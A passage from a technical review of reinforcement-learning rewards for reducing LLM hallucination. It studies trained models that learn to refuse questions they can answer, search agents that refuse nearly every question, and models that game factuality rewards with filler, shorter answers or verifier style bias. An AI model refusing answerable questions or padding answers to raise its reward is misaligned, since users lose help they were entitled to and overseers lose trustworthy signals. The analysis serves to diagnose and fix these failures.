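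### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose six of eight sampled answers are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Any reward that is higher for abstaining than for a wrong answer has this effect. When they sampled eight answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, such groups outnumbered the other groups that influence abstention.

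The push towards abstaining is usually right for the question that prompted it, but the same weights determine whether the model abstains on every other question. If most early updates favour "I don't know", the model also gives that response more often to questions it could answer correctly, and then produces fewer correct answers for training to reinforce.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't bring the model back

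Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty may not keep a model answering, even though the penalty grows as the model moves away from a starting point at which it answered nearly everything.

Let *a* be the chance that the model answers a question instead of abstaining, and *p* the chance that its answer is right. Answering earns m = p − (1 − p)λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is a · m. The model sets *a* through a logit v, with a = 1 / (1 + e^−v), and the slope of *a* with respect to v is a(1 − a). The reward therefore pulls on the logit with a force of

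a(1 − a) · m

The slope of the KL penalty contains the same factor. If v₀ is the logit of the starting model, the penalty pulls with a force of

−β · a(1 − a) · (v − v₀)

As *a* approaches zero, so do both forces. If a model starts out answering 99% of the time, the KL penalty pulls it back with a force of 1.15β once its answer rate has fallen to 50%. At an answer rate of 0.01%, the force is only 0.0014β, although the model is much further from where it started.

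The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. It is −β ln(1 − a₀), where a₀ is the starting probability of answering. For a₀ = 99% and β = 0.001, this is less than 0.005 points of reward. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would make the penalty infinite and keep the answering rate above zero, but RLHF doesn't measure it that way.

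### Three conditions for collapse

The fading forces explain why a model stays silent, but not why it falls silent on questions it can answer, where m is positive and the reward favours answering. For that, Che and colleagues need three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average over the training questions. In other words, the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
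- The questions share the internal signal that decides whether to answer, and that signal is bounded, so the model can't easily lift the questions it knows far above the rest.
- Abstaining is an action that the model takes during training, not a decision that someone makes afterwards.

In the class of models analysed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, if every question had its own logit, the model would settle close to the right decision on each question.

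An example shows how the second condition causes harm. Suppose λ is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%, and four fifths of the questions are hard. The model gets 25% of the hard questions right and 95% of the easy ones. Answering a hard question then loses 3.125 points on average, while answering an easy one gains 0.725. Weighted by how common they are, the hard questions lower the shared signal by 2.5 and the easy ones raise it by 0.145, so the downward effect is about 17 times as large.

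A developer watching this run would see the average reward rise from about −2.4 towards zero, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and might well mistake this for progress. The model may eventually start answering easy questions again, but with a bounded signal the wait grows exponentially with the separation those questions need.

### How GRPO turns every penalty into a penalty of 1

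GRPO adds a problem of its own once answers become rare. Consider a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The λ cancels, so a penalty of 100 trains the model no differently from a penalty of 1. If the single answer is right, its advantage is +√7. Averaged over such groups, the push towards answering is proportional to

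p · √7 − (1 − p) · √7 = (2p − 1) · √7

which is positive whenever p is above one half. The developer may have chosen λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 82%, but the model is learning to answer at 50%.

This error counteracts the collapse on some questions, but not usefully. Take a question that the model gets right 70% of the time. While groups contain several answers, λ still has an effect and GRPO pushes the model to abstain. Once most groups contain at most one answer, GRPO pushes it to answer. The model ends up giving about one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it answers.

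Che and colleagues checked the calculation by training a decision rule with four adjustable numbers on a fixed internal signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, the push was the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When they quadrupled the group size, the answering rate at which the behaviour changed moved by a factor of 3.79. The calculation had predicted a factor of about 4.

Two obvious repairs don't work. A developer can discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, but the expected push per sampled answer stays the same. With groups of eight and an answering rate of one in a thousand, it also takes about 125 attempts to get each useful group. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as He and colleagues did, makes λ matter again but doesn't prevent the collapse, because the forces fade with or without the division.

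### A collapse on questions the model could answer

To see whether a real language model behaves this way, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. To meet their first condition, they drew 80% of the questions from those the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time. The first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could directly measure the probability that the model would answer. They also avoided GRPO's division to rule it out as the cause.

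On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer the same questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. At the end of training, the reward's gradient was zero and the KL penalty's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as the theory predicts.

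The control run is the most convincing evidence that the hard questions caused the models to stop answering the easy ones. It used the same questions and random numbers and kept the KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median chance of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 throughout, in all three pairs of runs.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version shows that a model can recover, though few developers would keep training for thousands of steps after it had stopped answering. Even before training, this model, when given the option to abstain, answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean reached only 0.65, which suggests that the model still declined about a third of the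 questions.

The evidence has limits. Both models belong to one family, the researchers chose the mix to produce the effect, and chatbots do not abstain through a forced first token. Nobody has yet shown the same dynamics with refusals in free text. The theorem about full text generation does not cover ordinary transformers, whose answers and refusals share weights, so the evidence for them is only experimental.

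### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL used the same kind of reward and didn't collapse. Its λ was already 1, but Che and colleagues also point to its training questions, which probably didn't meet the first condition for collapse because they came with retrieved documents. The published figures support this for Llama, which got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong before training, so answering gained points on average at λ = 1.

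Gao and colleagues encountered the trap on Natural Questions without documents, where the same model initially answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 55.3% incorrectly. The first condition also helps explain why the TruthRL model abstained on nearly every CRAG question when a rule-based check replaced the language-model verifier. A verifier that rejects many correct answers lowers the measured accuracy, and can push it below the threshold even when the true accuracy is above it.

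Meeting the condition doesn't always lead to total collapse. With larger batches, Gao and colleagues' models lost accuracy early in training but kept answering some questions. Small batches don't always cause collapse either. Pan and colleagues used a batch size of 64 for their TruthRL runs on CRAG and saw no runaway refusal, though those runs lasted only 20 steps.

The condition may be common outside curated data. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a benchmark with λ = 1 on which only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. Its questions are deliberately difficult, but a developer who wants to reduce hallucination is likely to train on difficult questions too.

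### Rewarding abstention only where the model fails

Three methods from 2026 keep abstention as an action and change its reward. Their papers test them on different tasks and not against one another, so each method is best compared with the fixed reward.

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses the eight answers sampled for each question to judge whether the question is within the model's knowledge. If at least one is right, right answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. This reward alone wouldn't remove the trap, because it still favours abstaining when a group contains only errors and abstentions. KARL's first stage therefore uses a plain reward for half of the training questions, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Errors and abstentions score the same on those questions, so a group without a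 right answer provides no training signal. The second stage applies KARL's own reward to every question.

The table shows right / wrong / abstained per 100 Natural Questions.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-way, λ = 1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
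| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

If a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right answer counts for it, KARL is better than the three-way reward for Llama, with 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones. It is worse for Qwen, with 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues find KARL better for both models because their reliability score heavily penalises unanswered questions. The untrained Qwen scores 44.9 out of 100 on this measure, although it was wrong nearly twice as often as it was right.

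KARL's rule causes the extra errors. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, it has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, and when it does, KARL penalises abstaining on that question. The effective threshold for answering is therefore very low, and the developer has no λ to raise it.

Most of the gain over the three-way reward seems to come from the two-stage schedule. Llama trained with only the new reward from the start got 36.0 right and 14.0 wrong, close to the three-way result. The model must also still abstain sometimes after the first stage, so that the second stage has abstentions to reinforce. When all first-stage questions used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether. Training on questions that the model nearly always got right had almost the same effect.

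The best evidence for KARL comes from other kinds of question. On a set of biomedical questions, Llama got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% after the three-way reward. On hard reasoning tasks, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

### Reweighting the abstentions

TIAR, from Pan and colleagues, changes the advantages and leaves the rewards as they are. After GRPO has normalised the group's rewards, TIAR adds 1 − 2r to the advantage of each abstention, where r is the share of the group's attempted answers that were correct. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

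The researchers first included the same quantity in the reward. On hard questions, this raises the group's mean, which reduces the advantage of the rare right answers. Average accuracy across AbstentionBench fell from 67.1% to 66.3%, so they applied the adjustment after normalisation instead.

TIAR discourages abstaining where the model usually succeeds, which should help prevent needless refusals. But it encourages abstaining in the groups that Gao and colleagues say cause the trap. In a group with six errors and two abstentions, it raises each abstention's advantage from +1.73 to +2.73. It also has no effect on a group in which every answer is an abstention, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

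The measured effect of TIAR is small. Pan and colleagues score abstention with F1, which combines the share of needed abstentions the model made with the share of its abstentions that were needed. TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on F1 in 17 of 31 datasets and on accuracy in 11 of 24. Each result comes from one run of 20 steps. An adjustment of 0.3 times the full size did worse than both the full adjustment and none, which looks more like noise than a real pattern. TIAR might help, but these results are too close to chance to recommend it.

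### A refusal reward that adjusts during training

Search agents, models that look things up over several turns before answering, seem especially prone to refusing to answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a small fixed amount. When that amount is 0.05, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. Yet the agent learned to refuse 99.9% of the questions at this setting, while the same model got 49% right when refusals earned nothing.

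Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal", in which the model refuses because refusing is much easier than searching. GRPO's normalisation probably contributes. In a group made up of errors and refusals, it gives refusals the same advantage whether their reward is 0.05 or 0.9, and a new agent that searches badly will produce many such groups. The run had no KL penalty, so a weakening KL effect can't have been the cause.

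Their method, AWA-RL, sets a separate refusal reward for each question. It starts from

1 − p^γ

where p is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right, with a minimum of 5%, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. If p is 30%, refusing earns 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2. Answering pays when p exceeds the refusal reward, so γ = 1 gives a threshold of 50% and γ = 0.2 one of about 25%. The method then compares the refusal rate in each batch with the rate that these values imply. If the agent refuses too often, the reward falls, to as low as −1. If it refuses too seldom, the reward rises.

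The table gives right / wrong / refused per 100 questions, averaged over three question sets. In the last column, the agent had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Reward for refusing | Trained from scratch | After learning from examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 99.9 | – |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.0 / 7.9 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 |
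| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 / 29.5 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |

An agent trained from scratch is usable only with the adjustable reward. If the agent is first trained on examples, a fixed reward no longer causes collapse, and the adjustable reward's advantage shrinks to about four more right answers per 100 questions at nearly the same error rate. With more cautious settings, the advantage mostly disappears. A fixed reward of 0.4 gave 46.9 right and 19.3 wrong answers per 100, while AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 gave 48.4 right and 21.0 wrong. A developer with good examples may therefore not need the adjustable reward.

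Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to do worse on minority cultures and less widely used languages, so tying the reward to past success may teach an agent to refuse those questions more often. These averages would not show this problem.

### Always answering, with a confidence report

The remaining remedy removes the third condition by making the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. Whoever deploys the model then picks a confidence threshold and replaces answers that fall below it with "I don't know". Since the model never abstains in training, it can't learn to abstain on everything.

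Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. The reward was 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, analysed its own uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The table shows accuracy and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

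| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Confidence gap | Other datasets: accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The confidence term barely reduced accuracy, a much better trade-off than with most abstention rewards. A separate model that judges the finished answers can provide much of the same benefit, but this requires training and running two models.

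The reward for being right is essential here, since on the Brier score alone a model could do best by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. How heavily it should count is less obvious. If a right answer earns α and the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward is

αp − p(1 − p) = (α − 1)p + p²

With α = 1, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, being right more often always increases the reward, but only slightly when p is close to zero. Going from 0% to 10% adds 0.01, compared with 0.11 when α = 2. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight above 1 and use 2. A weight of 1 was evidently enough for Damani and colleagues' model, which started at about 40% on HotpotQA.

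Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee holds for bounded proper scoring rules but fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. Under that score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence averages 0.5 for correctness minus a confidence penalty of 0.69, or −0.19 in total. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is the better result until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

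Che and colleagues used this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mix of questions that had made it stop answering. The share of answerable questions on which the model's confidence cleared the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model, confidence cleared the threshold on 98% of answerable questions. However, these confidence values came from a small probe of the model's internal state rather than from a number the model wrote.

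*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) questions whether a model's written confidence measures correctness. Models answered a question and rated their confidence before being told about the next step, in which they saw their answer again and chose whether to commit to it or say "I don't know". Across four non-reasoning models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

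Kumaran measured this by how often a committed answer had a higher rating than an abandoned one, and how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The rate for committed answers was higher than the rate for right answers by a median of 20 percentage points for ratings from 0 to 100, and 13 for ratings in words. The difference was about 2 points when confidence was taken from the probabilities of the answer letters. Those probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better, at 62% to 80%, than the two kinds of rating did, at 51% to 68%.

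A gap like this could arise simply because a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence passes some level. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the letter probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. A developer who sets a threshold on such ratings would therefore be selecting partly for answers the model is inclined to commit to, whether or not they are correct.

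This is a good reason not to trust the confidence of a model that hasn't been trained on it. It is a weaker objection to the training itself, because the models in Kumaran's tests hadn't been trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. That reward raised the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one from 54% to 69% on HotpotQA and to 68% on the six other datasets. Models can therefore be trained to give confidence ratings that follow correctness to some extent, though the average probability of the answer's tokens did slightly better on HotpotQA, at 72%. With a gap of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets, a developer who keeps only the answers rated above 90% can't count on nine in ten of them being right.

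## How can long answers be penalised without becoming short, vague or off topic?

A model can avoid the risk of getting a short factual question wrong by answering "I don't know". A biography contains dozens of claims, and any of them could be wrong. If the model has low confidence in one date among thirty claims, it should usually leave that date out. But training typically gives the whole biography a single reward, which doesn't show which claim lowered it. Factual precision also ignores missing information, so a model can raise it by writing less or by switching to a subject on which it is more accurate.

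In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factuality. One of them, FAITH, shortened the average biography from 274 words to 3, and the resulting model had the highest factual precision of the six they compared. The biographies shrank because the model was fine-tuned on short answers, not because it was penalised, but a reward based on precision would have favoured such short biographies.

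In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues at Meta asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then changed the subject, giving many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but a model could do just as well on both measures by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

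### A reward with three parts

The Meta team's reward adds terms for detail and relevance:

r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the number of checkable claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 instead.

The first term is close to factual precision. The extra 1 prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, while one with 30 true claims out of 40 scores 0.73. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this term favours more claims even when precision stays the same. At a precision of 70%, going from 20 claims to 40 adds 0.016. The detail term adds only about 0.007 for the same change when λ is 0.01, so most of the reward for length comes from the term meant to measure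 precision. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds roughly as much reward as 10 percentage points of precision.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of these terms. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
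|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision improved both precision and the number of supported claims but produced the lowest win rate in the table. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer judging by factuality figures alone would have picked this model. The relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. The Meta team's main model uses precision and relevance, with λ set to zero.

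In this study, DPO on length-matched pairs reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as online reinforcement learning with the relevance term, but its win rate was only 37.8%, which is 16.6 points lower. The training method explains only part of that gap, because the DPO pairs also took no account of relevance. The precision-only run is a fairer comparison because it left out relevance too, and its win rate was 43.5%. By that comparison, about a third of the gap came from the change of training method and the rest from the relevance term.

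The main model was also weaker than its average on questions chosen to be hard even for frontier models. Its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but its win rate was 47.1%. The reward doesn't teach the model new facts about obscure subjects, so some of the extra claims may well be background, like the immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer.

### How much filler gets through?

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the Meta result with about a tenth of the training steps, updating only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual requests, compared with about 20 points on each in the original. The number of supported claims fell by roughly a tenth. The researchers acknowledge that such short training provides only weak evidence about the full method.

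Amatya and colleagues' analysis of the reward itself is more useful. They labelled supported claims that don't address the prompt as "filler" and found that the reward rose with the amount of filler in a biography, because the relevance term was too weak to offset it. A model can therefore raise its reward by adding filler. They call this reward hacking, but their short run doesn't show that training made the model add more filler. Filler appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, which is the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that gave long answers.

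They also compared all five methods on the same tests, and none clearly beat the untrained model. Once filler was excluded, the Meta reward raised a combined measure of precision and detail in biographies by 1.7 points. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Nearly all of that drop came from the supervised fine-tuning done before the penalty was applied, which had already lowered accuracy to 23.6%.

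### No reward for an answer with any error

Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took a simpler approach. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 only if the verifier finds no contradictions. Padding an answer can't raise this reward, even with true claims, and an added false claim can reduce it to 0.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers to general requests. The last column is the average result on ten tests, including AlpacaEval, that cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

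| Training | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, other topics | AlpacaEval | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Continuous reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On topics other than biographies, training with the binary reward produced answers that were barely more accurate than training with the continuous one, which used VeriScore's claim-by-claim checks. The two rewards differed more clearly in their effect on answer quality. AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.4% from their starting level with the binary reward and by 22.8% with the continuous one. Mathematics and coding scores changed little under either reward, so the damage was mainly to open-ended answers.

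The biographies became shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The same model also abstained more on short questions when the prompt allowed it. These figures are per 100 questions. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Before: right / wrong / abstained | After: right / wrong / abstained |
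|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20 / 71 / 8 | 18 / 27 / 55 |
| GPQA | 49 / 50 / 1 | 44 / 28 / 28 |

This is a good trade, because the model gave 44 fewer wrong answers on PopQA and about two fewer right ones. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

The model kept answering, which is surprising because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns 1, the same as a right answer. In terms of the three-way reward, λ is infinite and the answering threshold is 100%. Something other than the reward must therefore keep the model answering, probably the KL penalty. When Chen and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β, a value of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers and 0.003 prevented them, although their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001.

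They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the ten tests, which partly explains the preserved skills. The continuous-reward model in the table lost well over 10% on AlpacaEval, so the rule may not have limited losses equally in both models.

### Is an all-or-nothing reward harder to exploit?

The argument for the binary reward is that it gives no partial credit for style or padding. An answer with a false date scores zero, however well written it is and however many true statements it contains.

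The drawback is that real improvements can go unrewarded too. An answer with one contradiction scores zero, just like an answer with ten. If all the sampled answers score zero, they give GRPO no training signal.

The binary reward also favours short answers more strongly than a reward equal to the share of claims that don't contradict the evidence. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 5 claims earns the binary reward 77% of the time, and one with 30 claims earns it 21% of the time. The share-based reward would average 95% for both answers.

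Chen and colleagues think their reward protected answer quality because it both judged the answer as a whole and allowed only two scores. Binary scoring was not enough by itself, since the quality of general answers still fell when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5. A continuous reward that penalised only contradicted claims led the model to make true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles.

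### Do different verifiers explain the disagreements?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if a judge found every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the key points that a good answer should contain fell from 46% to 33%, and the model's win rate on creative-writing prompts fell from 21% to 11%. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, coverage fell from 36% to 16%. In early runs with that model, answers shrank so quickly that the team added a fixed penalty for very short ones.

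The choice of model can't explain this, because the Washington team also trained Qwen3-4B, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 41.7 to 43.0. A more likely explanation is that the Washington team's verifier rejects an answer only for contradictions, while Wang and colleagues' judge also rejects it for unsupported sentences.

That difference matters a lot in a long answer. Song and colleagues found that 2.8% of claims were contradicted and 45% were unsupported. At those rates, an answer with 23 independent claims would have a 52% chance of containing no contradiction but only about a one-in-a-million chance of being fully supported. The real gap is smaller, because the judge in the Wang study could use its own knowledge when a prompt came without a document. Even so, a strict verifier leaves a model few ways to earn the reward except by saying less. When Qwen wrote biographies from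 memory, fewer than 1% of its answers were fully supported after training with any of Wang and colleagues' rewards.

The two studies also differ in their training prompts, their measures of detail and the Washington team's stopping rule, so the verifier probably explains only part of the disagreement.

It explains even less of the apparent conflict between the Washington and Meta results. The continuous reward that did so badly on AlpacaEval seems to have scored only the claims, not relevance. That makes it comparable to the Meta team's precision-only run, which also lost quality, rather than to the run with a relevance term. On this point the two studies largely agree.

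*Only Say What You Know* compares the continuous and binary rewards on the same models. Its score combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the continuous reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the continuous reward and 68.1 with the binary one. The choice of reward made almost no difference to the score, but the score doesn't measure relevance, where the Washington team saw the continuous reward fail.

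Comparing absolute scores across these studies is risky. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, factual precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

### Rewarding what the answer should contain

If a reward does not penalise omissions, a developer can list what the answer should cover and score it against that list. Wang and colleagues had two language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question, and a third model merge the lists. Covering all the required points earns 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only after that. The best overall reward weighted full support at 50%, coverage at 40% and a judge's preference at 10%.

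With this reward, 27% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported, coverage was 50% and the creative-writing win rate was 29%. All three figures are better than before training, although the gain in support was about 70% smaller than with the stricter reward. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 55%, but only 10% of answers were fully supported.

A checklist still doesn't penalise filler. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that does. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, and a statement counts towards precision only if it is correct and necessary. With equal weights, an answer with 80% coverage and 80% precision scores 0.80. If true but irrelevant statements lower its precision to 40%, the score falls to 0.53. The facts about immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer would therefore lower the reward.

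Checklists written by other models may include facts that the trained model never learned, which could encourage it to guess. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a Baidu study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build the checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. During training, a verifier marks each item as stated, contradicted or missing. One reward term is the share of all items that are stated, and another is the share stated among those either stated or contradicted. A separate model, trained on the checked claims, estimates the truth of everything in the answer without a search.

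The table shows how the balance between these terms affected Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki tests long answers on Wikipedia topics, and its recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. The win rates compare each trained model with the starting model on two other sets of questions.

| Weights: list coverage / list accuracy / truth | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
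|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 43.5% | – | – |
| ⅓ / ⅔ / 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| ¼ / ¼ / ½ | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truth alone again produced the highest precision and the answers the judge rated lowest, even though this verifier works quite differently from the Meta team's. The mixed reward kept the detail and still raised precision by 12 points.

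The win rates above 90% are less impressive than they look because the starting model had no instruction tuning, its answers grew several times longer during training, and the judge's instructions included comprehensiveness. When Li and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, factual precision in biographies rose only from 61.1% to 65.0%. Recall on LongFact, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, rose much more, from 41% to 69%, so training mainly made this version state more of the information it already had.

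The method also takes only about 2 seconds per answer to compute the reward, compared with 11 for VeriScore, after a one-time preparation of about 20 hours. But the checklist can't reward a fact that the model never stated in its eight samples. The truth model was right on about 83% of claims in a balanced test. Li and colleagues warn that relying on the model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes.

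### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, faced the same problem with a 235-billion-parameter medical model. The simplest penalty subtracts the share of claims that fail verification. They describe how models can game this penalty by shortening their answers or by diluting the rate with trivial truths. If 3 claims out of 30 are false, adding 30 trivial truths lowers the rate from 10% to 5% without correcting any of the errors.

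Their remedy for dilution is to weight the claims. They group claims that mean the same thing and count each group once, so repeating a fact in other words gains nothing. Each remaining claim gets a weight w, and the penalty becomes

h = (sum of w over failed claims) / (sum of w over all claims)

A claim fails if the evidence refutes it or leaves it uncertain. The weights are meant to make an error in a diagnosis count more than one in a side remark. However, each weight, w, is the similarity in meaning between the claim and the closest sentence in the answer, which is a doubtful measure of importance. A truism such as "Sleep is important for health" would get nearly full weight if it stood as its own sentence, while a drug dose in a long sentence might get less.

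Their remedy for excessive caution is to apply the penalty only once the model does the task well. A list of medical criteria gives each answer a task score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = s − g · h, with g = σ(10 · (s − 0.85) / 0.2)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The factor g is below 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. A model that is still learning to give useful advice therefore faces almost no penalty for false claims.

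Such a steep switch can give a more useful answer a lower reward than an equally inaccurate but less useful one. If 20% of the weighted claims in each answer fail, a task score of 0.80 gives a reward of 0.78, but a task score of 0.90 gives only 0.72. This reversal happens between those two scores whenever more than about 12% of the weighted claims fail. Before this training, about 8% of claims failed on average, so the problem would mainly affect answers that were less accurate than usual.

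The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty cut hallucinations by about as much but severely reduced the HealthBench score. Dou and colleagues tested the weighting and the delayed penalty together, so the delay alone could explain the gain over the fixed penalty.

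## What happens when the penalty is combined with human-feedback training?

Developers of chat models rarely train for truth alone. They also train for answers that people like, usually with RLHF or with DPO on preference pairs. Those preferences create their own incentives about guessing and hedging, which compete with a penalty on fabrication.

### The effect of human feedback on its own

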